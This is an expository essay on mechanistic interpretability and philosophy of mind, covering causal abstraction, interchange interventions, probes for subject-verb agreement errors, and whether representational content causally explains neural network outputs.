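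The researchers took two such algorithms and tried every way of assigning their variables to groups of neurons. After leaving out redundant variants, they found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also searched in the opposite order, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in each part as logical operations. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

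They then trained many networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 in the narrowest networks to 3,700 in the widest. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four functions. Large language models do many tasks, which may reduce the number of rival explanations, but they also have far more neurons, which may increase it.

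These counts probably overstate the disagreement. The researchers treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can compute a variable in one layer and pass it on to the next, so that both places hold it. Two different algorithms that both fit are a more serious problem, unless one is a less detailed version of the other. Perfect IIA can therefore support the claim that a network's states can be read as an algorithm's variables, but not the claim that this is *the* algorithm the network uses.

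### Counting control as explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the theorem may be good news, because its proof shows how to control a network. For any change to the algorithm's variables, the proof specifies a change to the network with the same effect on the answer, and an experimenter can set one variable without disturbing the others. In Woodward's account of causation, a good explanation provides this kind of control. They are therefore inclined to say that matching an algorithm under some recoding is sufficient for implementing it, as well as necessary. They compare the theorem to proofs, presented as positive results, that any agent with a certain kind of successful behaviour must have a corresponding internal structure.

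They acknowledge that some of these interventions may be too complicated to carry out or even to find. The untrained Pythia models raise a more basic difficulty. With the right map, an experimenter can make such a model name the right person, but the algorithm cannot explain how the model does the task, because the model cannot do it. Most of the computation that selects the answer happens in the map, which is not part of the network. Being able to control a model through a complicated map is therefore weak evidence about what happens in ordinary runs.

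### Predicting what happens on new inputs

For open-ended tasks, Geiger, Harding and Icard also want an explanation to help predict behaviour on new inputs, and they expect simple recodings to be better at this. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found with linear maps can predict when a model will make mistakes. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their most successful method has four steps:

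1. Use DAS on familiar examples to find the subspace that holds a variable.
2. Run the model on a new, altered input and save the state of that subspace.
3. Copy this state into runs on several familiar examples that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how often the results are the ones that the algorithm predicts. The more often they are, the more likely it is that the model answered the new input correctly.

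They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to predict whether an answer was correct. Half of the test answers were correct, and guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives each method's best score on four of the ten kinds of altered input.

| Altered inputs | Copying the variable | Model's confidence | Probe on the last token | Probe outside the variable's subspace |
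|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John task with names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.541 |
| Price check in another currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.556 |
| Multiple-choice questions with distracting text | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.698 |
| Instructions with different wording | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.660 |

Copying the variable was the best method for eight of the ten kinds of altered input, and on average its AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was large for the names and the prices, where researchers know the algorithm well, and small for the other two tasks, where they know only part of it. The AUROC for the prices fell from 0.856 to 0.624 when Huang and colleagues scored the outputs by the probabilities of the first few tokens instead of checking the answer itself.

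The probes show why new inputs matter. On familiar inputs, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.955 for the price check, higher than the 0.907 for copying the variable, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. Many features of a network's state predict correct answers on familiar inputs, but Huang and colleagues found that few still did on altered ones, and that these were mostly the features with causal effects on the answer.

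States with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted the model's behaviour better, but this pattern did not hold when IIA was close to 100%. Some states in early layers had a very high IIA and still predicted mistakes poorly. The model probably computes the variables in these states whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing between states with similar IIAs by how well they predict behaviour.

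Their experiments used only linear maps, so they cannot show whether non-linear maps would predict mistakes as well. Sutter and colleagues provide some evidence on this from another test with the 410M Pythia model. Their main experiment tested the map on new sentences, but the names in them could also have been in the map's training data. When they used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained model, so its earlier success had probably depended on memorised names. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was reasonably high.

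Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, even with a very flexible map. Testing on unseen inputs may still not distinguish between rival algorithms in a trained network. In the task with three pairs of objects, non-linear maps fitted both algorithms on unseen inputs. Those inputs came from the same distribution as the training data, so a stricter test would use new kinds of input on which the two algorithms should lead to different mistakes.

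### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should state exactly which causal question an experiment answers. They use Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causation, which distinguishes what goes together, what happens when we intervene, and what would have happened in a particular case if we had intervened. They illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

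| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict whether the model refuses | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Interventions here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, and it will also work for new attacks |
| For one harmful request, a change to the activations would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work for other requests |

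A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. This result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which the study took to imply the strongest kind of claim. Some of the papers may have meant something weaker.

Joshi and colleagues also consider claims about particular cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for simple edits, since a researcher can rerun a network on the same request with one state changed and see whether it refuses. It is harder to decide which other states to hold fixed, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did with attention, and to tell whether the edit changed only the intended property.

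The most useful part of their proposal for causal abstraction is the equivalence class, the set of explanations that the available tests cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. If any alignment map is allowed, the equivalence class for a network that meets the theorem's assumptions includes every algorithm for the task that fits inside the network. A perfect IIA then gives no reason to prefer one of these algorithms, since each would have scored the same. Restricting the maps, testing on new kinds of input and repeating the search on an untrained network can each make the class smaller.

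The claim that language models check a price against a lower limit holds up fairly well under this scrutiny. Wu and colleagues' linear map for Alpaca still worked with new price ranges and answer words. Huang and colleagues used the price-checking algorithm's variables to predict Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mistakes with unfamiliar currencies. These results support the claim that a subspace in each model plays the role of a price-checking variable for this family of questions. They do not show that either model uses only one algorithm, or that the same variable is used for every question about prices.

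## Whether a wrong internal state explains a wrong answer

Huang and colleagues could predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would make a mistake, but explaining a mistake takes more than predicting it. The researcher who suggested that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb was claiming that a state inside BERT misrepresented the word and led to the wrong answer.

### A cause cannot be mistaken

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models, like people, handle simple agreement well but do worse when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", a middle-layer activation lies on the plural side for this sentence, and earlier experiments showed that later layers use which side it lies on to choose the verb. These findings suggest, but do not establish, that the model took the subject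 to be plural.

But this state might stand for "a plural subject, or a singular one with a plural noun after it", just as the frog's state might stand for "fly or bee". That description is true of this sentence, so the state would not be wrong. It would still have caused "are", but as a mechanical fault, like a crack that makes a pipe leak, and not by misrepresenting the subject.

To find out whether a misrepresentation caused the error, Millière and Buckner propose a further test:

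1. Take a sentence with a singular subject after which the model picks a plural verb.
2. Check whether a probe reads the state as "plural".
3. If it does, shift the state until the probe reads "singular", leaving other information intact.
4. See whether the model now picks a singular verb.

Suppose a language model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe decodes the model's internal state as "plural". Researchers can change that state to "singular" and check whether the verb becomes correct. If it does, some researchers regard this as defeasible evidence that the state misrepresented the subject. If the probe already decodes "singular" before the change, the error probably arose elsewhere, or the later layers use the state differently from how the probe decodes it.

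### "Modify" and "correct"

Harding gives a more exact version, which starts with a "modify" intervention. The researcher chooses a target *q*, a list of probabilities for the property's possible values, and changes the activation from *h* to *a*(*h*). The change must meet two conditions. It must bring the prediction of every successful probe *g* that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers closer to the target:

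*D*(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < *D*(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*)).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the target is "singular" with certainty, *D* is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the probe assigns to "singular". Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers *D* from 3.3 bits to 0.3. The other condition, as in Harding's test of use, is that probes for other properties keep about the same predictions. Any change will disturb those predictions a little, so Harding suggests comparing the disturbance with that from random changes of the same size.

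A "correct" intervention is a "modify" intervention whose target is the true value. Under Harding's definition, a state misrepresents a property if a "correct" intervention improves the output "in an expected way". The test compares outputs before and after the intervention, using inputs that the system got wrong. In the example of the key and the cabinets, probability should move from plural to singular verbs, so a shift from "are" to "were" would not count.

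Copying in a state from another sentence corrects the model's state only if the model represented that other sentence correctly. A state from "The key to the cabinet" may not carry "singular", even though the sentence has a singular subject. The experiment shows what would have happened if the model had been in the state it reached for another input. Explaining the wrong answer requires knowing what would have happened if the model had represented the original input correctly.

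### Nudging a recurrent network

An early experiment came close to a "correct" intervention. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries its state forward in a hidden activation and a memory cell. The researchers trained probes to predict the main verb's number from the network's states, then compared sentences where the network assigned a higher probability to the right verb with sentences where it assigned a higher probability to the wrong one.

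The probe on the second layer's memory cell averaged 91% accuracy on the first group and 65% on the second. Probes trained separately for each word position already did worse on the second group at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. After the misleading noun, their accuracy on this group fell below 50%. Since there were only two possible answers, they gave the wrong number more often than the right one. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the states no longer contained the information, but this result is what we would expect if the states misrepresented the number.

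They then intervened as follows:

1. Let the network read up to the subject and stop.
2. Use four probes, for the hidden activation and memory cell of each layer, to predict the number of the verb.
3. Calculate how the prediction error depends on each value in the state, and move the state a small step towards the correct label.
4. Let the network read the rest of the sentence, and compare the probabilities of the two verbs.

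The test set had 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical kind.

| Sentences | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| Nonsense | 70.7 | 75.6 |

The first increase is only three sentences, from 32 to 35, because there were so few natural sentences. The second is about 18 sentences out of 369. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network at first slightly preferred "suggest" to the correct "suggests". The nudge lowered the log-probability of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 but hardly changed those of "suggests" and the words in between. Probes also decoded the correct grammatical number more accurately later in the sentence, even from parts of the network the researchers had not changed directly.

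This is reasonable evidence that the network's later processing used the probed information, but weaker evidence of misrepresentation. The researchers don't report a comparison with random nudges of the same size, or whether the sentences they repaired were the ones the probes had misread.

### Wrong answers from right states

A model can have the right information and still answer wrongly. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on models adding three-digit numbers. The probes could decode both the model's answer and the correct one, even when these differed. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found something similar for Basque, where a network's state largely contained the information it needed even when it predicted the wrong suffix.

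Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, combine this finding with an intervention on transformers. They gave models a list that paired eight nouns with eight tasks, followed by 64 random tokens, and asked for the task paired with one of the nouns. When the models answered wrongly, probes still identified the right task more often than the 12.5% expected from picking a listed task at random. The median was 29% across 14 models, and the highest was 65%.

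In a version with six pairs and a longer distraction, the researchers steered eight models away from the answer each had given and towards the answer the probe decoded, without using information about which answer was correct. Accuracy rose for every model, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length corrected only 2–18% of the errors. Steering also made 3–36% of the correct answers wrong, because the probe sometimes decoded the wrong answer.

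Since this steering aims at whatever the probe decodes, it should mostly repair errors where the probe already decodes the right answer. Judged by the probe, the repaired states were not wrong. Yet an intervention that raises the probe's confidence in the true answer and disturbs nothing else would count as "correct", so these states would be misrepresentations under Harding's definition. That classification could be justified if later layers decode the state differently from the probe. Without evidence that they do, it is better to require a wrong reading before the intervention, as Millière and Buckner do.

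Corrections along a probe's direction often fail. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along a hallucination probe's direction corrected no errors in any of seven models at any of six strengths. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes identified hazards with an AUROC of 0.982, but the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), however, steering helped models count objects in pictures on all four datasets, until the researchers made it too strong. A failed correction may mean that the internal state did not cause the error, or that the researchers changed the wrong layer or used the wrong strength.

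### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Even a perfect repair would not show that the original state was *wrong*. Millière and Buckner therefore make their test conditional on an independent theory of what the state should represent. Such theories usually appeal to the state's function, meaning what is supposed to cause it and what the system is supposed to use it for. Training could give a network's state its function. Next-word prediction favors states that track whether the subject is singular or plural, because they help predict the verb. If training selected the state for that reason, a plural state for "The key to the cabinets" fails to perform its function.

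On Shea's account of task functions, a state is incorrect if it leads later processing to treat the input as having a property it lacks. The standard of correctness comes from the behaviour that learning has stabilised, so a state can be wrong even when every layer applies its weights correctly. Harding replaces the task function with a task that the researcher stipulates. This makes experiments possible, but whether a state misrepresents the input then depends on which task the researcher chose.

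It is less obvious what training selects for. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model's internal states should be judged against the training data, not against the truth. People sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are", so training rewards a model for giving "are" some probability there. But if most writers use "is", a model that gives "are" the higher probability is wrong by either standard. The choice of standard matters more for popular misconceptions, where the most common continuation may be false.

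The main alternative is to determine a state's content from its causal role alone, without appeal to history. Geiger and colleagues show why this makes error hard to explain. Suppose a network implements the "same or different" circuit, except that one mismatched pair puts it in the state it normally enters for matching pairs, so it answers wrongly. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresented the pair as matching. But we could write a second circuit whose variable has an exception for that pair. This circuit fits the network perfectly, and under it the network misrepresents nothing. To call the state mistaken, we have to prefer the less accurate circuit, perhaps because it is simpler, or because a larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it.

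Theories that base content on a system's history also have a drawback. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a being with our causal organisation but no evolutionary past, whose states would have no content on theories that rely on selection. Similarly, if someone produced a trained network's exact weights by chance, the copy would respond identically to every intervention, but on such a theory it could not misrepresent anything, at least until it began to learn. Cameron Buckner's forward-looking alternative is that a state's content is what the system's own error correction tends to make it indicate better over time. This account suits a system that is still learning better than a model with fixed weights.

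Function seems the better source for ordinary language models, since their training is well documented and we can say what it rewarded. But correcting a state cannot test which of these theories is right.

### Repairing the state or pushing the answer

Even if the state's function is to track the subject, the shift might repair the verb merely by pushing the output towards "is". For example, suppose a layer holds *n*, which is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and *r*, the influence of other nouns, which is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones. The later layers write "are" if *n* + *r* is positive.

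Now suppose a researcher trains a probe on sentences in which the other noun always has the same number as the subject. A probe that adds *n* and *r* is then always right. Using it to correct "The key to the cabinets" gives:

| | *n* | *r* | Probe's score, *n* + *r* | Probe reads | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | plural | "are" |
| After the shift | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | singular | "is" |

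The network appears to pass Millière and Buckner's test even though *n* is correct throughout, because the probe is detecting which verb will come next. As with erasure, the remedy is to train the probe on sentences in which the two properties vary independently.

Experiments on subject-verb agreement in transformers are open to the same alternative explanation. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single late-layer direction that controls agreement in six language models. Flipping the state along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. But Schiffman found the direction partly through its effect on the probabilities of "is", "was", "are" and "were". Flipping also affected other verbs, such as "has" and "have", so the direction does more than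 promote those four words. It could still represent whether the next verb is plural, rather than whether the subject is.

Interventions on earlier layers give better evidence. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed BERT's internal state within an eight-dimensional "number subspace". At layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb form 91.7% of the time to choosing the incorrect one 84.6% of the time. When only the subject revealed its number, changing the state at the subject's position in the early layers was enough to make nearly every verb wrong. By the last layers, BERT relied on the state at the verb's position instead. The same intervention on words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting them, while intervening in a random subspace of the same size raised its perplexity,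 a measure of prediction error, about 53-fold. General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation for the wrong verbs. However, Hao and Linzen mostly made right answers wrong, so they did not test whether wrong states explain BERT's own errors.

Several further results would help separate a repaired representation from a push on the verb:

| Test | If the state misrepresented the subject | If the shift only pushes the verb |
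|---|---|---|
| Apply the same shift to errors for which the probe already reads "singular" | It repairs few of them | It repairs about as many |
| Move the state only to a value typical of singular subjects | This is enough | A larger shift may be necessary |
| Where the model continues "The key to the cabinets fell, so she picked" with "them", apply the shift | "Them" becomes "it" | "Them" remains |

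The pronoun test is especially useful because "fell" has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so a push towards singular verbs should not affect the pronoun.

Another approach is to find separate states for the subject and the verb. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features for "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb" in Pythia-70M. Removing such features from the states of plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. A correction may therefore need to remove "plural" instead of adding "singular".

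A researcher could use these features to examine the model's own agreement errors. If "plural matrix subject" is active for "key", removing it should also switch off "generate a plural verb" and restore "is". If only the verb feature is active, removing it may still restore "is", even though the model did not represent the key as plural.

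## Whether a used state shows that its content does causal work

Suppose a model wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and every test from the previous section indicates that it used its "plural subject" feature. The feature is active, and removing it changes the verb to "is" and corrects a later pronoun. This would be good evidence that the model uses a state that tracks the number of the subject. A philosopher could accept all of this and still deny that what the state *means* had any effect on the verb.

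### Vehicle and content change together

The argument for this denial applies to erasure, patching and steering alike:

1. Inside a network, an experimenter can change what a state represents only by changing the state.
2. The later layers compute the output from the numbers in the state, using fixed weights.
3. The same change in the numbers would therefore have had the same effect on the output if the state had represented something else, or nothing.
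4. To credit an effect to one of two factors, an experiment must vary that factor without the other.
5. So an experiment inside the network cannot show that the content, as opposed to the vehicle, made the difference.

Better data can help to separate correlated properties, but no choice of sentences makes a state's content change while its numbers stay the same.

In the circuit for the "same or different" task, for example, *B*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. Geiger and colleagues explain that such a variable gets its content from its place in the circuit and from an assumption about what the inputs and the output represent. Suppose the first two inputs stand for prices instead of shapes. *B*₁ then means "same price" instead of "same shape", but it is still 1 exactly when *A*₁ = *A*₂. Every equation of the causal abstraction still holds, and every interchange intervention has the same result.

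This relabelling is less contrived than it looks, because the networks trained on the task received each object as a random list of numbers. There were no shapes for *B*₁ to be about, so the networks' perfect interchange intervention accuracy supports "same shape", "same price" and "same face" equally well.

Relabelling has limits. Once we decide that the inputs are shapes, the experiments rule out many contents for *B*₁, such as "the first shape is a circle". Interventions can therefore narrow down what an intermediate state represents, given the contents of the inputs and outputs, but they cannot establish those contents.

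*An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content* (Bernache Maldonado, 2025) discusses theories on which a state has its content because of what it does. On such a theory, a state might count as representing a plural subject because it makes the model write "are". It would then be circular to say that the state makes the model write "are" because of its content.

In another case, one team trains a network to compare shapes, and another team trains a network to compare prices. By coincidence, they use the same lists of numbers to encode the shapes and the prices, the same starting weights and the same encoded examples in the same order. Gradient descent is arithmetic on these numbers, so both networks end up with the same weights. If training history determines content, a state in one network represents "same shape" and its counterpart in the other represents "same price".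 The two networks then differ in content, and not just in how we describe them, yet every patch, erasure and steering vector has the same effect in both.

### Egan: content as a gloss

Some philosophers think we should expect this. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), divides a computational explanation of a mental capacity into a "theory proper" and an "intentional gloss". The theory proper describes the vehicles, the algorithm, the mathematical function the mechanism computes, and general facts about its normal environment. The gloss describes the vehicles as representing things such as edges or joint angles. It helps readers see how the mathematics explains the capacity, but Egan thinks the theory proper is enough to explain the mechanism's success.

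One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision. It takes the brightness at each point of an image and computes a function, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which makes sharp changes in brightness easier to detect. The filter would compute the same function if it were part of a hearing system. Another is a theory of reaching in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. A sailor who knows where the ship and some buried treasure are relative to port can do the same subtraction to plot a course to the treasure.

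Egan also describes a case similar to the two networks. A mechanism called Visua computes depth from the differences between the images in the two eyes, and its states vary with the edges of objects. Its physical duplicate, Twin Visua, is on a planet where light behaves differently, so the same states vary with shadows. Both mechanisms run the same algorithm and help their owners see what is around them. A textbook for both planets would have to say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. In Egan's story, readers on Earth need an appendix to this textbook to learn how anyone sees an edge.

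She concludes that the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on what the audience wants explained, and that no natural relation between the state and the world settles it. For the "same or different" network, the theory proper would include the three comparisons and the algorithm for making them. "Same shape" would belong to the gloss, and this explains why relabelling changes none of the results.

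### One gate, two computations

Egan's view requires a fact about which mathematical function a mechanism computes. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, doubts that the mechanism alone determines that function. He considers a gate with two inputs and one output, each at a high or low voltage. The output is high if at least one input is high. If high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes OR. If low voltage stands for 1 and high for 0, the same gate computes AND, because the output is low only when both inputs are low.

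Shagrir connects S to an arm with a sensor on each side of its grasping surface. The example works if the connections are as follows:

| Contact makes an input | The arm moves when the output is | Contact needed for movement |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | On either side |
| Low | Low | On both sides |

Both arms contain the same gate, S, but we explain the first arm's movements by taking S to compute OR and the second's by taking it to compute AND. On Shagrir's semantic account, the voltages represent different things in the two arms. A high output represents contact on at least one side in the first arm, while a low output represents contact on both sides in the second. If content determines which function S computes, Egan cannot include the function in the theory proper and leave content in the gloss.

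In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the differences between the arms are causal, not semantic. They concern how the sensors' voltages affect what the device does. She argues that once we specify these facts, content determines nothing further.

Egan's reply seems right about predicting the arm's movements. An engineer with a wiring diagram could predict them all without asking what a voltage means, and an experimenter could discover the wiring by intervening on it. But Egan also concedes that some of the relevant facts lie outside S. Nobody could tell from experiments on S alone whether to call it an AND gate or an OR gate.

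An earlier example shows that the ambiguity does not depend on swapping 0 and 1. In Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, a gate has three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and otherwise middle. We can sort the voltages into 0s and 1s at either boundary:

| Inputs | Output | 1 means over 5 volts | 1 means over 2.5 volts |
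|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND when the boundary is at 5 volts. Shagrir pairs it with another gate that computes "exclusive or" at the same boundary, and together the two gates add two one-digit binary numbers. Both gates compute OR when the boundary is at 2.5 volts, so the device no longer adds.

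Interchange interventions cannot distinguish between these descriptions of the first gate. Copying an input voltage from one run into another always gives the output expected of an AND gate under one boundary and an OR gate under the other. Both descriptions fit perfectly without the complicated maps that make causal abstraction trivial. An experimenter can learn more by looking further downstream. If later components respond when the gate's output moves from 4 to 6 volts, but not when it moves from 2 to 4, the rest of the system uses the 5-volt boundary.

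Harbecke and Shagrir argue from this kind of indeterminacy that, because a single physical state can realise several formalisms, content can be causally relevant even if the computation is not sensitive to it. On this view, what the voltages represent in Shagrir's example would help make the device an adder.

This gives content an explanatory role, but perhaps a smaller one than a defender of content wants. The same input voltages produce the same output voltages whether or not the device counts as an adder. Content would help explain why the device *adds*, but one could explain why the output is at 6 volts without mentioning content.

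### A reply from neuroscience

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards and argues that content sometimes meets them. Those standards allow content into the theory proper only if scientists classify states partly by their contents, and only if a natural relation, not convenience, determines those contents. Egan also requires a change in content to change "the system itself". Heemskerk interprets this as a change in what the system does, or how it does it, when it exercises some capacity, such as recognising faces.

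Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao. He argues that the study classifies states by what they represent, and that encoding and decoding relations determine these contents. The system's own ability to discriminate and decode limits which contents researchers may assign, so they cannot choose contents only because readers find them easy to follow.

Under Heemskerk's test, changing a language model's state from "plural subject" to "singular subject" counts as a change to the system, because the model now writes "is". The difference in content between the shape network and the price network doesn't count, because both networks do the same thing in the same way. His reply therefore works best for content that depends closely on what a system can discriminate, and doesn't work for content that depends on a distant history.

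Heemskerk also challenges the idea that a mechanism keeps its function wherever we put it. Brain cells can adapt to the statistics of their inputs, so a piece of visual cortex moved into another system might stop computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian. A network with fixed weights cannot adapt like this. But if our two teams resumed training, and new shapes and new prices had different codes, their networks would soon differ. Their shared weights would have been a temporary coincidence, but such a coincidence is possible.

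### Whether content can be an interventionist cause

Rescorla defends the causal relevance of content within an interventionist theory. A later paper, *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (Rescorla 2018), applies interventionism to psychology in general. On this view, psychologists explain an outcome by saying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed certain factors, including psychological states. The claim "If the model had represented the subject as singular, it would have written 'is'" has the same form, and patching can show that it is true.

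Rescorla rejects the assumption that computation is purely formal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains how one could do without it. The rules of a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, specify how to replace one symbol with another, but not what makes two marks count as the same symbol. We usually classify symbols by shape, but we could also classify them partly by what they mean. A rule for changing one symbol into another would then apply to meaningful states, even though the rule doesn't refer to meaning.

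If we classify states this way, the shape network and the price network go through different computational states. We could then no longer claim that they perform the same computation, but they would still contain the same numbers, and every intervention would still have the same effects in both.

Counterfactual tests can classify too many properties as causes, which is a general problem for this kind of defence. Suppose that yesterday a model's state for "The keys" lay on the plural side of some direction. Today's state then lies on the plural side exactly when it lies on the same side as yesterday's. So it seems that if today's state had not been on the same side as yesterday's, the model would have written "is". But the state's relation to yesterday's state doesn't produce "are". Content might be related to the output in the same way, so defenders of its causal role need a test that distinguishes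 properties that produce the output from those that only pass the counterfactual test.

One of Woodward's conditions on interventions creates a further obstacle. An intervention on X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Suppose that content cannot change unless its vehicle does. Any intervention on the content then also changes the vehicle, which affects the verb on its own. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed", because it changes more than the intended variable. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 and 2010 that, on Woodward's original definition, no property that depends on a physical basis in this way could be a cause, because nobody can change it while holding the basis fixed.

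Woodward replied by amending the definition so that an experimenter has to hold other causes fixed only if they can be set independently of X. If C necessarily cannot change without a change in V, it is impossible to change C while holding V fixed, and our failure to do so is not evidence about what causes what. *Exclusion Excluded* describes the robust debate that interventionism started over whether its supporters may reject the principle that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal work for anything else.

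Causal abstraction needs something like Woodward's amendment even when content is not at issue. In the hand-built network for the "same or different" task, changing *B*₁ requires changing the neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂. If that disqualified *B*₁ as a cause, no variable in a high-level model of a network could be a cause.

But the amendment protects only content that the vehicle determines by itself. Let H be a network's training history, and suppose that content depends on V and H together. We can then vary content with the vehicle fixed, by comparing networks with different histories and the same weights. For any two histories *h* and *h*′, and the same input,

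P(Y | do(V = *v*), H = *h*) = P(Y | do(V = *v*), H = *h*′).

The defender of content therefore faces a choice:

| What determines content | Can it vary while the vehicle stays the same? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle and its role in the network | No | Content can count as a cause if we accept Woodward's amendment |
| The vehicle and its history | Yes | The part that depends on history makes no difference to the output once the vehicle and weights are fixed |

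Training history is still a cause of the output in another sense. A model trained on different sentences would usually have different weights and would choose different verbs. Training affects the output by shaping the network, and an experiment on the finished network holds the results of training fixed.

### Explaining why an answer is right

The vehicle and the weights explain why a network wrote "yes", but explaining why "yes" was right also requires some connection between the vehicle and the world.

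This distinction is central to Nicholas Shea's defence of content. On his view, correct representation helps explain why a system's behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Shea among those who think that psychology may classify states by their relations to things outside the head. Tyler Burge compares this to classifying hearts. Whether a lump of tissue is a heart depends roughly on whether its biological function is to pump blood, which is not a fact about the tissue alone, yet physiologists find the category useful.

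An experimenter can test the role of these outside relations by leaving the network unchanged and changing how the world affects its inputs. Suppose a network answers the "same or different" task perfectly, and the experimenter then gives every object a new random code each time it appears, even within a pair. Matching objects now have different codes, so both comparisons come out as "different" and the network always answers "yes". If "yes" is correct half the time, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

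The network's weights have not changed, and it responds to each list of numbers as it did before. It fails because *B*₁ no longer varies with whether the objects match. So to explain its earlier success, we have to mention this relation between *B*₁ and the objects.

Egan can agree with nearly all of this, because her theory proper includes facts about the normal environment, such as which features of the world an internal state varies with there. Shea thinks that such a relation, together with the way the system uses the state and the history that stabilised that use, amounts to content. Egan thinks that "content" is only a convenient way of talking about it. The experiment with scrambled codes shows that the relation matters, but it does not settle whether to call it content.

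Shea's view also better explains the two networks with the same weights. One succeeds at comparing shapes and the other at comparing prices, and their different relations to the world explain these successes. However, on this view content is no longer an alternative to the vehicle as an explanation of the output, so the view does not settle whether content helped cause the network to answer "yes".

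### Content based on resemblance

O'Brien wants content to affect behaviour itself. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, sets out the problem as three widely held claims that cannot all be true:

- Mental states cause behaviour because of their contents.
- Properties within the brain do not determine those contents.
- The brain causes behaviour because of its own internal properties.

Most attempts to escape the contradiction look for "narrow" content, which internal properties do determine. Critics object that narrow content isn't *about* anything in the world. O'Brien thinks philosophers have been too vague about what "about" means. He starts from the idea that a representation needs a user as well as a vehicle and an object. For a mental state, being about something then consists largely in enabling its owner to respond selectively to that thing.

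A theory of content therefore has to explain how a vehicle's relation to an object could give its owner this ability. O'Brien thinks that causal theories cannot explain this, and turns to resemblance instead. *Does Resemblance Really Matter?*, a commentary on his essay, calls the result a "second-order similarity theory". In such a theory, relations among the vehicles match relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances between towns. A vehicle need not look like its object. The relations among the vehicles are internal to the system, so they can affect what it does.

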